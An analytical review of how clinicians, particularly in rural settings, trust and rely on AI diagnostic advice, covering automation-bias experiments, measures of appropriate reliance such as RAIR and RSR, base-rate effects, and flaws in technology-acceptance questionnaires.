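A clinician who trusts an AI program may still not use it because her patients distrust it. *Trust in AI-Supported Screening in General Practice Among Urban and Rural Citizens* (Wewetzer, Goetz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,790 residents of a state in northern Germany, conducted in late 2023. Rural residents reported less trust in AI diagnoses than urban residents did, averaging 3.63 and 3.38 respectively on a six-point scale where lower scores mean more trust. Trust in physicians' diagnoses did not differ significantly between the two groups (1.93 rural,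 1.99 urban).

Rural residents trusted AI less than urban residents did, but they did not trust their doctors less. The gap in trust in AI was small. If one urban and one rural resident were picked at random, the urban resident would trust AI more about 55% of the time. Where people lived also did not help predict their trust in AI diagnoses once the researchers accounted for people's general attitude to AI in medicine.

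In the pneumonia study, 19 of the 21 community health workers expected patients to trust them more than the app. Some hoped the app would make families take their diagnoses more seriously, but they also feared that a visible mistake would make them lose trust that had taken years to earn. Three said they would not tell patients if the app malfunctioned or its result differed from their judgment.

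A clinician who expects her patients to react badly to AI may answer "no" when a survey asks whether she plans to use it. Researchers could mistake her answer for distrust of the software unless they also ask how she thinks her patients would react.

### When distrust is warranted

Some rural clinicians doubt AI advice, and one good reason can be that nobody may have checked whether the program works on their patients. Chang and colleagues found that among US hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 60% of rural ones had tested most or all of their models for accuracy on local data, compared with 75% of urban ones. The figure for independent hospitals was 41%. The gap between rural and urban hospitals had grown from 8 to 15 percentage points in a year because urban hospitals increased their testing faster. Rural hospitals also tested less often for bias, which is when a model works worse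 for some groups of patients than for others.

McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, describes a similar divide that Paige Nong and colleagues found in the 2023 survey. Of hospitals with predictive models, 61% had tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias. These figures probably cover only hospitals that tested most or all of their models, since the government brief gives nearly the same figures for that group and reports that 80% tested at least a few for accuracy. Wealthier hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to test them. Nong warns that rural hospitals often buy "off the shelf" products designed with a different population in mind.

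Huang, Williams and Helle (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in rural health care*, a policy paper from the US National Rural Health Association, write that rural patients are often older and have more complicated illnesses, and that the data developers use to train AI include too few of them. They add that many tools suit the pace and structure of urban care.

A model can even give worse advice in a village clinic when it is just as good at telling sick patients from healthy ones. The share of its alerts that are correct is:

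$$\text{Share correct} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Here s is the share of sick patients the model flags, f is the share of healthy patients it flags by mistake, and p is the share of all patients who have the disease. Suppose a model flags 80% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones. Its alerts are correct 64% of the time in a referral hospital where 10% of patients have the disease, but only 14% of the time in a village clinic where 1% have it. A village nurse who expects most alerts to be wrong is judging the program accurately, even if its developer advertises the hospital figure. As with Epic's sepsis alerts, a flag is still informative, since a flagged patient at the clinic is about 14 times as likely to have the disease as the average patient there.

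Clinicians have reason to be cautious even when AI advice is usually right, because they may be held personally liable for following a bad recommendation and get little credit for following good ones. Huang, Williams and Helle write that it is largely unresolved who is responsible when AI contributes to harm, and that rural facilities have less access to lawyers and ethics boards. In the veterans' survey, 72% of clinicians were moderately or very apprehensive about accountability and liability, slightly more than the 69% who felt that way about accuracy.

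Working alone makes both problems worse, because a nurse in a remote clinic has nobody to ask about surprising advice and may never hear whether it was right.

These reasons justify caution about a particular program, but not rejecting AI advice in general. An untested program may still be accurate. Isolation also makes advice more valuable, because a nurse with no specialist to consult must otherwise rely on her own judgement, which may also be untested. Good results from clinics like hers should reduce her doubt if it comes from missing evidence. If they would not, she doubts the program for some reason other than its accuracy.

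Small clinics cannot easily produce that evidence on their own. If a program catches about 80% of cases of a disease, a clinic needs roughly 100 patients with the disease to estimate that figure to within 8 percentage points. If 1% of patients have it, the clinic has to see 10,000 people, which takes about a year at 40 a day, and someone has to establish the true diagnosis of each one. Twenty clinics using the same program could gather enough cases in a few weeks by pooling their records, but the result would be an average across the clinics and could hide one where the program does badly.

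## Calibrated and blind reliance on advice

A nurse's reliance on a program's advice is calibrated if she follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice more often than she would by chance or habit, and blind if she follows the advice whether or not it is right. If her clinic's pooled records show that the program gives correct advice for 80% of patients, she still has to judge whether her patient is among the other 20%.

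### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

These ideas come from research on automation in general, including Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 work on its misuse and disuse. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe misuse as the failures that occur when people "inadvertently violate critical assumptions" and rely on a machine inappropriately. A nurse would do this if she used a program designed for adults on a small child. Disuse occurs when people reject what a machine can do. For clinical advice, the matching terms are overreliance and underreliance.

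Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for people to understand fully, so trust should match what the system can do. *The more you know* (2019), a study of highly automated driving, describes trust as calibrated when it corresponds exactly to a system's capabilities and performance, with neither misuse nor disuse.

Trust that matches a program's average performance is not enough for good decisions about patients. If a nurse correctly believes that a program is right 80% of the time and therefore rejects a random 20% of its advice, 80% of the advice she rejects will be correct.

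Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, explain that people can do better than always or never following an AI when some of its errors are systematic, because they can learn to recognise the pattern. A nurse might learn, for example, that a program calls chest pain harmless whenever the heart tracing is normal. She can then use her own judgement for those patients and follow the program for others. If all of an AI's errors are random, there is no pattern to recognise, and people get the best results by always following it if it is better than they are on average and never following it if it is worse.

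### Two rates

To measure this ability, Schemmer and colleagues ask people to answer alone, show them the AI's advice, and then let them change their answer. If the person and the AI agree from the start, the final answer reveals little about reliance, because the person may simply have kept her own view. The measure therefore uses only the cases where exactly one of them was right at first:

$$RAIR = \frac{\text{cases where she switches to the AI's correct answer}}{\text{cases where she was wrong and the AI was right}}$$

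$$RSR = \frac{\text{cases where she keeps her own correct answer}}{\text{cases where she was right and the AI was wrong}}$$

RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance. A low RAIR means underreliance, and a low RSR means overreliance.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, about half of which take this approach. Most of the others use an older method that counts anyone who ends up agreeing with wrong advice as overreliant, even a nurse who would have made the same mistake without the program.

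The two rates are only informative together. A nurse who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who never follows it has the reverse. Adding the rates and subtracting 1 gives a simple measure of how well she tells right advice from wrong:

$$D = RAIR + RSR - 1 = RAIR - (1 - RSR)$$

D is how much more often a clinician adopts the AI's answer when it is right than when it is wrong. It is zero if she always follows the advice, never follows it, or decides by tossing a coin.

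### A thousand patients

Suppose a nurse and a program each judge whether 1,000 patients need to go to hospital. The nurse alone is right for 60% of patients, and the program alone for 80%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning the program is equally likely to be wrong whether the nurse is right or wrong.

| Who is right | Patients if the program is 80% accurate | Patients if it is 60% accurate |
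|---|---|---|
| Both | 480 | 360 |
| Only the program | 320 | 240 |
| Only the nurse | 120 | 240 |
| Neither | 80 | 160 |

With the 80% program, they disagree about 440 patients. Now take two nurses who each adopt the program's answer for 240 of those 440. One is selective, and all 240 of her switches are to correct advice. The other switches at random. The number of right decisions is:

$$\text{Right} = \text{both right} + RAIR \times \text{only program right} + RSR \times \text{only nurse right}$$

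The selective nurse has a RAIR of 240/320, or 75%, and an RSR of 100%, so she gets 480 + 240 + 120 = 840 patients right. The random switcher adopts 54.5% of the program's answers that differ from her own, whether they are right or wrong, so she gets 480 + 174.5 + 54.5, or about 709. Both nurses used the program for every patient and took its advice over their own equally often, yet their accuracy differs by 13 percentage points. No one could tell them apart from a log of every change of mind without also knowing the correct answers.

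| How the nurse uses the advice | RAIR | RSR | Right with the 80% program | Right with the 60% program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows it | 0% | 100% | 600 | 600 |
| Always follows it | 100% | 0% | 800 | 600 |
| Switches at random | 54.5% | 45.5% | 709 | 600 |
| Switches selectively | 75% | 100% | 840 | 780 |

The random switcher does worse than a nurse who always follows the program. Some skill at spotting errors may not be enough to change that. A nurse with a RAIR and an RSR of 60% adopts right advice more often than wrong advice, but she gets only 744 patients right, so her patients would do better if she followed everything. Schemmer and colleagues give the condition for beating the AI alone:

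$$RSR \times \text{only nurse right} > (1 - RAIR) \times \text{only program right}$$

The left side is what the nurse saves by rejecting wrong advice, and the right side is what she loses by rejecting correct advice. For the selective nurse, the left side is 120 and the right side is 80. For the nurse with rates of 60%, they are 72 and 128.

The assumption of independent errors is generous, because a nurse and a program may both tend to get the same patients wrong, such as those with unusual symptoms. If they were both wrong about 160 patients instead of 80, and each had the same overall accuracy, the nurse would be right when the program was wrong for only 40 patients. Perfect judgement about when to follow the program would then give 840 right decisions instead of 920.

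### When local data are missing

The last column of the second table gives the results if the program's accuracy falls to 60%, perhaps because the clinic cannot supply the test results the program needs. Always following the program is then no better than ignoring it, and neither is switching at random. The nurse who always follows it makes 200 fewer right decisions than when it was 80% accurate, while the selective nurse makes only 60 fewer if her two rates stay the same.

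A nurse may be able to judge when to rely on the program's advice, because errors caused by missing data are often systematic. If she knows that the program has no troponin result, she can be wary when it classifies chest pain as harmless. But she needs to know which data the program lacks, and in Pinggu the doctors had not even received written instructions.

An acceptance model would not show the program's decline until the nurse noticed it. If she learned to use the software in a well-equipped hospital, she may still think highly of it when she works in the village.

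Counting right decisions also gives every error the same weight. Sending a healthy woman to a hospital two hours away is an expensive mistake, but keeping a woman with a heart attack at the clinic can kill her. A nurse who follows all advice to transfer patients and questions all advice to keep them may get fewer decisions right but save more lives.

### What trust does to the two rates

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure on 200 people recruited online, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong about half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw the words that had most influenced it.

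Without explanations, the RAIR was 29.6% and the RSR was 71.9%. People therefore adopted wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they adopted correct advice, and D was only about 1.5 percentage points. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but these people mostly stuck to their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong. With explanations, D rose to about 8 points because people adopted more correct advice.

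People who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. The two effects were nearly equal in size (standardised weights of 0.06 and −0.05), so greater trust went with following more correct advice and more incorrect advice. In the example of the 1,000 patients, suppose more trust raises a nurse's RAIR by 5 points and lowers her RSR by 5 points. She then makes 10 more right decisions with the 80% program (16 gained, 6 lost) but no more with the 60% program (12 gained, 12 lost).

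A model that includes trust can predict how much advice people follow without predicting how well they choose which advice to follow. This experiment supports that only modestly, because trust had small effects and the researchers measured it after people had seen the AI's advice. The task was also too hard for people to reliably spot the AI's mistakes, since they judged only about 55% of the reviews correctly on their own, little better than guessing.

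A clinician usually knows more about her patients than these people knew about hotel reviews. But 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers, so researchers have rarely measured the two rates in experts doing their own jobs.

### Wrong advice from a language model

Doctors who know their subject and have learned about AI's weaknesses can still follow its wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 participating physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations.

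The researchers randomly gave half the physicians the original recommendations and the other half versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from then scored the answers on their possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in half the cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
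|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the errors in the other cases did not worsen performance on those three, the physicians' reasoning scores fell by about 28 points in each case with an error, and the share of correct top diagnoses fell by about 37 points.

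According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. An acceptance model would have correctly predicted similar rates, since both groups had the same training and the same tool. But the gap in their scores came from the quality of the advice, which acceptance models do not include.

A defender of acceptance models could reply that the physicians' trust was reasonable. Few would expect ChatGPT to make a serious mistake in every second case, so the trial measured how physicians react when a usually good source of advice fails without warning. That is fair, but clinicians can face the same situation when a program that worked well in a hospital is moved to a clinic without a laboratory.

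The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none, or which of the physicians who gave wrong answers would have been right on their own. It used GPT-4o, which newer models have long overtaken, but this matters less because the researchers planted the errors themselves. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy using a similar design, with ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 physicians.

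### A low opinion of AI is little protection

An older experiment suggests that doctors who think less of AI do not follow less of its advice, and that an acceptance questionnaire would therefore not identify those at risk of overreliance. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a diagnosis, and two of the diagnoses were wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

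Radiologists rated the same advice as lower in quality when it was labeled as coming from an AI. Under TAM, this should have made them less willing to use it. But the label did not significantly affect the accuracy of their diagnoses, whether the advice was right or wrong. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to matter, or that the ratings did not reflect what the radiologists really thought. The experiment did not test TAM directly, because the doctors could not choose whether to see the advice.

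The main difference was between specialists and non-specialists. Among the internal medicine and emergency doctors, 42% gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, and only 17% rejected all the wrong advice. Among the radiologists, both figures were 28%. Each doctor saw only two cases with wrong advice, so these labels are rough. None of the personal characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured predicted who would be misled.

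Doctors often felt less confident in their diagnosis when they had followed wrong advice, so many seem to have had doubts they didn't act on. Wrong advice also did more damage in cases where people who read X-rays are known to make mistakes, such as when disease is hidden behind the heart. A second opinion would be valuable in these cases, but doctors are also least able to check it there.

This is relevant to rural care because a family doctor in a small hospital may have to read X-rays with no radiologist on site. The follow-up study's title, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, describes the benefit of good advice. Doctors with less training in a task make more errors that good advice can correct, but they are also more exposed to bad advice.

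Long experience in a specialty only partly protects clinicians from following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

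The ten correct suggestions gave the radiologists good reason to trust the system, as knowledge-based trust requires, but those ten were not representative of the suggestions that followed. Similarly, a nurse who tries a program on ten ordinary coughs learns little about how it handles a rare infection.

Skilled mammogram readers can also have more to lose from a computer aid. Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without one. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* reports that the aid helped the 44 weaker readers find 1.6 percentage points more of the relatively easy cancers, but the six best readers found 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones when they used it. Six readers are too few to settle the matter, but the result is a reason not to assume that only beginners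 need to be careful.

### Explanations and biased models

In 2023, before most clinicians had used a language model, Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues tested whether clinicians could notice when an AI's stated reasons were bad. They showed clinicians nine written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure (HealthDay, 2023). The clinicians estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases without AI as a baseline.

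According to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), the participants worked at hospitals in 13 US states and saw six AI predictions, with or without explanations, including some from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline, that a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and that explanations did not reduce the harm.

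The model's errors were systematic, the kind a person should be able to recognise. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who saw this had a reason to reject the prediction, but on average the clinicians did not recover from the model's mistakes.

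An acceptance model could predict that explanations would make clinicians more willing to use an AI, even a biased one, unless they noticed the bias. The experiment suggests that they often did not notice it, or did not know what to do about it.

Later experiments on explanations measure reliance on correct and incorrect advice separately. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people had a higher RAIR when explanations included examples than when they listed the features behind a prediction. But people who saw examples also had an RSR 1 to 25 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval) than people who saw no explanation. The examples made people more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was correct or incorrect.

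*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result. Explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied on the AI appropriately by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, explanations increased agreement with the AI by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. People overrode 40.0% of incorrect advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Appropriate reliance can therefore increase because people follow more of the advice overall, if most of it is right.

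Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians mostly used an AI's explanation to check their own thinking. But they deferred to the AI more if they saw its suggestion before making up their minds, above all when it came with an explanation from a language model. The report adds that less experienced clinicians are more likely to let the explanation replace their own reasoning.

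### Following part of the advice

RAIR and RSR are based on the assumption that a clinician either accepts or rejects advice, but treatment decisions are often less clear-cut. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive care clinicians think aloud as they chose treatments for real sepsis cases shown on a screen. The AI was trained on past patients' records. For every four hours of a patient's stay, it could recommend one of 25 treatments, each combining one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of drugs that raise blood pressure.

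The researchers found four patterns of behaviour:

- Some clinicians ignored the AI in every decision.
- Some negotiated, by choosing which parts of a recommendation to follow, adjust or delay.
- Some considered each recommendation and either accepted or overrode it as a whole.
- Some relied on the AI, accepting at least part of its recommendation in every decision.

A clinician who gives the recommended fluid but waits an hour before starting the drug has followed only part of the advice. She may be right, since nobody knows the best treatment for an individual patient with sepsis. But researchers cannot calculate RAIR or RSR for her decision without a known right answer.

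Explanations made the clinicians see the AI as more useful and gave them more confidence in their own decisions. TAM predicts that greater perceived usefulness increases the intention to use the system, and that may well have happened. But the explanations did not appear to make the clinicians' treatments match the AI's recommendations more often, so the higher usefulness ratings were not a sign that clinicians were following more advice. With 24 clinicians, the study could have missed a small effect.

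Partial reliance is also common outside intensive care. In the Kenyan trial, clinical officers followed more than half of AI Consult's red alerts only in part. To judge those decisions, evaluators would need to know which part of each alert the officers followed.

Si, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases*, show why a clinician might want to accept one part of an AI's advice and question another. They trained people to act as patients with asthma or unstable angina, a dangerous kind of chest pain. The actors consulted primary care providers in Luohe, China, and then put the same cases to chatbots, with 40 consultations for each.

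| Share of consultations with | Primary care providers | ChatGPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| A correct diagnosis | 25.0% | 92.5% |
| A correct drug | 10.0% | 100% |
| Unnecessary tests | 35.0% | 92.5% |
| Inappropriate or possibly harmful drugs | 20.0% | 67.5% |

ChatGPT's diagnoses were far better than the providers', but it suggested an average of 5.5 drugs per patient, compared with their 0.65. Longer lists are more likely to include both a right drug and a wrong one. Providers would have done best to take the chatbot's diagnosis seriously and shorten its prescription. In a log of accepted advice, a provider who did that would appear to trust the chatbot only partly.

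### When following everything would be better

The results from Luohe also support an argument for blind reliance. If providers' errors and ChatGPT's are independent, then in 1,000 such consultations, only ChatGPT would have the right diagnosis in about 694, and only the provider in about 19. A provider who followed every ChatGPT diagnosis would get those 19 wrong. But if she tried to catch them and also rejected even 3% of ChatGPT's correct advice, she would lose more correct diagnoses than she gained.

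This argument is strong where an AI is much better than the person using it, and newer models have probably widened that gap. It is also a good reason to take underreliance as seriously as overreliance in places with few trained staff. But the actors portrayed only two diseases and gave scripted answers, while a real patient may be confused or have three conditions at once. The calculation also covers only the diagnosis, and following every prescription would have given two thirds of the patients a drug they should not have had.

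Blind reliance has another drawback that an average does not show. A nurse who never forms her own view cannot notice when a program gets worse, as in the example where its accuracy fell from 80% to 60%. Even a nurse who is right to follow nearly all of the advice needs enough independent judgement to notice when doing so no longer works.

Experiments show doctors gaining little from good AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the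 physicians who worked without it.

The physicians thus gained about an eighth of what the model could have added. One explanation is underreliance, meaning that they saw the right answer and rejected it. They may also have asked the model poor questions and never seen its best answer. A technology acceptance model cannot distinguish these explanations, because physicians in both cases can have the same intention to use the tool.

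Training may help doctors ask an AI better questions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that other recent work points to larger benefits when doctors learn how to use language models. The physicians in Pakistan had such training and scored well with error-free advice, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. Training doctors to get more out of an AI may therefore not teach them when to reject its advice.

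Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians working with AI did not outperform the AI alone. By Schemmer and colleagues' condition, this means the physicians lost at least as much by rejecting correct advice as they gained by rejecting wrong advice.

### Evidence from real patients

Most of these experiments used written cases or images, so a wrong answer could not harm a patient. Doctors may be more careful with real patients, or less careful at the end of a long shift.

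Clinicians already get automated advice from many electrocardiogram machines, which print their own interpretation of the heart tracing. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in the care of infections, cites a study of tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. They corrected the other three quarters, which is better than most doctors managed in the X-ray experiment. They were looking for a familiar pattern that they could check on the same sheet of paper.

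A trial of a newer tool found no sign of copying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A computer classifier could not reliably tell the two sets of notes apart, and they did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

This is evidence against wholesale adoption of the chatbot's assessments, but it doesn't show that the doctors' reliance was calibrated. Doctors who weighed each assessment and already agreed with it would leave the same notes as doctors who never read it. To tell these two groups apart, researchers would have to record what each doctor thought before seeing the assessment and whether the chatbot was right.

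## What questionnaires can and cannot measure

Recording what a clinician thinks before she sees AI advice takes effort, so most researchers use questionnaires instead. In most surveys, people who rate AI as useful and trustworthy also say they intend to use it. Some of that consistency could come from the questionnaires themselves.

### Intention in place of use

Only 3 of the 18 samples in Dingel and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis, with 478 people between them, included a measure of use. In these samples, intention and use had a correlation of 0.75, or 0.85 after correcting for measurement error. The corrected figure means that intention accounts for 72% of the variation in use. In Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw's word processor study, students' intentions accounted for only about 12% of the variation in their use 14 weeks later.

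What counted as use may explain part of the difference. In *Radiation Oncologists’ Perceptions of Adopting an Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Contouring Technology*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2021) surveyed 307 doctors and students in China about a program that outlines tumours on scans. Dingel and colleagues cite this survey as evidence that intention predicts use. It is probably one of their three samples, and if so, it supplies nearly two thirds of the people in them.

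Zhai and colleagues measured use with three yes-or-no questions rather than computer records: whether respondents had used the automated contouring system, whether they recommended it to others, and whether they had ever overridden it. But 184 of the 307 respondents had never used the system. For them, the first item became "I am preparing to use the automated contouring system", which states an intention. The survey's correlation of 0.79 between intention and use therefore partly reflects measuring intention twice.

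Correcting for measurement error does not solve this problem. The correction is:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\alpha_1 \alpha_2}}$$

Each α is the reliability of one scale, meaning how closely the answers to its questions agree. In this survey, α is 0.98 for intention and 0.80 for use, so the formula raises the correlation from 0.75 to 0.85. The formula assumes that the errors are random. If two scales agree because their questions are nearly the same, it makes that agreement look even stronger.

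The choice of measure matters for rural care because UTAUT predicts that poor facilitating conditions stop people from acting on their intentions. In the Chinese survey, facilitating conditions had a weight of 0.46 on intention but only 0.004 on use. This is weak evidence against UTAUT because a doctor can be "preparing to use" a program that her hospital does not have. A fair test needs records of what people did, such as the computer logs that Venkatesh and colleagues used.

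### Cause and effect on the same form

Common method variance is variation that two scores share because researchers collected them in the same way. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. They will agree both that AI is useful and that they intend to use it, so the two scores will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

Suppose that this habit accounts for a share m of the variation in every score and is unrelated to what people really believe. Then:

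$$r_{\text{observed}} = (1 - m)\,r_{\text{true}} + m$$

If m is 0.3, two unrelated beliefs will have an observed correlation of 0.30. Working backwards from the uncorrected correlations in the meta-analysis gives these results:

| Correlation with intention | Observed | True value if m = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Performance expectancy | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Effort expectancy | 0.49 | 0.27 |
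| Perceived risk | −0.19 | −0.70 |

Respondents' habit of agreeing with questionnaire statements adds a positive correlation to every pair of scores, so it inflates positive relationships and hides negative ones. Without this effect, perceived risk would be the most important factor, although it seemed to be the least important.

The value of 0.3 is only an assumption, and a different bias would have a different effect. People who simply like AI may rate its benefits high and its risks low, which would make the negative correlation with risk look stronger than it is. The meta-analysis cannot show which bias is larger. *A fast form approach to measuring technology acceptance and other constructs* (2008) similarly argues that TAM could not be robustly tested because nearly all earlier studies had used only Likert scales, on which people rate how far they agree with a statement.

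Researchers often check for common method bias by testing whether a single factor explains most of the variance in the answers. Choudhury (2022), in *Factors influencing clinicians' willingness to use an AI-based clinical decision support system*, surveyed 119 clinicians at a university hospital in Wisconsin who had used a program that recommends how much blood to transfuse. A single factor explained 51% of the variance, just above the usual limit of 50%, and Choudhury acknowledges common method bias as a limitation.

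Zhai and colleagues found that a single factor fitted their data badly and concluded that the bias was insignificant. That conclusion goes too far, because a single factor would still fit badly if an answering habit accounted for 30% of the variation and other causes for the remaining 70%.

The Wisconsin program also shows how far opinions and behaviour can differ. On a five-point scale, clinicians agreed that it was easy to use (3.76) and made them more effective at transfusion (3.64), and they disagreed that it put patients at risk (1.83). Yet according to an earlier study that Choudhury cites, clinicians accepted only about 49% of its recommendations. They may have been right to reject the others, but nobody could have guessed the acceptance rate from the ratings.

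### Questions that mean nearly the same thing

Arnulf and colleagues (2014) give a simple example in *Predicting Survey Responses*. Someone who rates "Today is Monday" as very true will almost certainly rate "Tomorrow is Tuesday" the same way. The two answers correlate because of what the words mean, so researchers could have predicted the correlation without asking anyone.

Gefen and Larsen (2017), in *Controlling for Lexical Closeness in Survey Research*, tested how much of TAM they could recover in this way. They used latent semantic analysis, which measures how close words are in meaning by how often they appear in the same texts or alongside the same other words. They ran it on 84,836 articles from the business press and, separately, on 162,929 from general newspapers. They represented each word as a list of 500 numbers, and each item in Davis's questionnaire as the sum of the lists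 for its words. They then analysed the similarities between items as if they were correlations between people's answers.

The items fell into the three groups that TAM predicts: usefulness, ease of use and intended use. Four of the 15 items fitted more than one group, so Gefen and Larsen dropped them, as researchers often do with real answers. They then estimated TAM's equations from the rest:

| Path | Business press | General newspapers |
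|---|---|---|
| Ease of use to usefulness | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Usefulness to intended use | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Ease of use to intended use | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.15 |
| Variation in intended use explained | 53% | 53% |

This is the usual pattern for the technology acceptance model (TAM), but nobody had filled in a questionnaire, and the articles were not about people's opinions of a particular program.

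The best evidence that wording alone cannot account for everything TAM surveys find about intention comes from the same paper. Gefen and Larsen repeated the analysis with questions from a 2003 survey of online shoppers and compared the results with the shoppers' real answers. The link from ease of use to usefulness was again about as strong in the newspapers (0.62 and 0.68) as among the shoppers (0.67), but the links to intention nearly disappeared. Word similarity explained 2% of the variation in intended use with the business articles and none with the newspapers, whereas the shoppers' answers explained 67%.

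Gefen and Larsen also report that a model fitted freely to the shoppers' answers was significantly better than one that took the strength of each item from the articles. Their figures support this for the newspapers, where the measure of misfit rises from 62.8 to 138.3. For the business press it rises only to 71.1, which could easily be due to chance. The difference they report, 67.2, is the gap between the newspaper and business press figures. Unless one of the figures is a misprint, the business press articles predicted how the questions group together about as well as the shoppers' own answers did.

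Another reply is that words appear together for a reason. Journalists may write about ease and usefulness in the same article because easy tools really are more useful. In that case, the newspapers contain some of the same knowledge as the shoppers' answers, and the overlap does not make TAM false. But another survey confirming the link between ease and usefulness adds little evidence.

The problem extends beyond TAM. *Semantic algorithms can detect how media language shapes survey responses* cites earlier studies in which the meaning of the questions explained up to 86% of the variation in the correlations between measures of leadership. *Trust and Distrust as Artifacts of Language* applies the method to questions about trust and intended use. A doctor who agrees in a survey that a program's recommendations are reliable can hardly deny that the program would help her work, so the two answers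 will be correlated in any hospital.

The wording of questions affects the correlations between answers much more than the level of the answers. A researcher can predict from the wording that people who find AI useful will intend to use it, but not whether 20% or 80% of the nurses in a district find it useful.

### Opinions of unfamiliar systems

The Chinese tumour survey gave users and non-users the same questions in different tenses. Users rated "I find the automated contouring system useful in my job", while non-users rated whether it would be useful. Zhai and colleagues then analysed both groups together, although users were reporting experience and non-users were guessing from a page of text and pictures. Among non-users, 22% showed some resistance to the program, compared with 11% of users. Using the program may have reassured people, or reluctant people may have avoided it.

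People who know little about a system may have only one general feeling about it, which they express in every answer. The survey in Gansu, where few respondents had worked with AI decision support, shows signs of this. Zhu and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.966 for 30 questions covering seven factors, and present it as evidence that the questionnaire was reliable. Alpha measures how closely the answers to a set of questions agree. It should be high within one factor, but there is no reason for it to be so high across factors that are supposed to differ.

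Alpha also rises with the number of questions, so the figure needs some unpacking. For k questions with an average correlation of r̄, it is:

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{r}}$$

With 30 questions and a standardised alpha of 0.968, the average correlation between two questions is 0.50, presumably after the researchers reversed the scores for negative questions. Only about a tenth of the possible pairs come from the same factor. Even if those pairs were perfectly correlated, questions about different factors would still have an average correlation of about 0.45. The respondents barely distinguished between, say, how easy AI is to use and whether it threatens their jobs.

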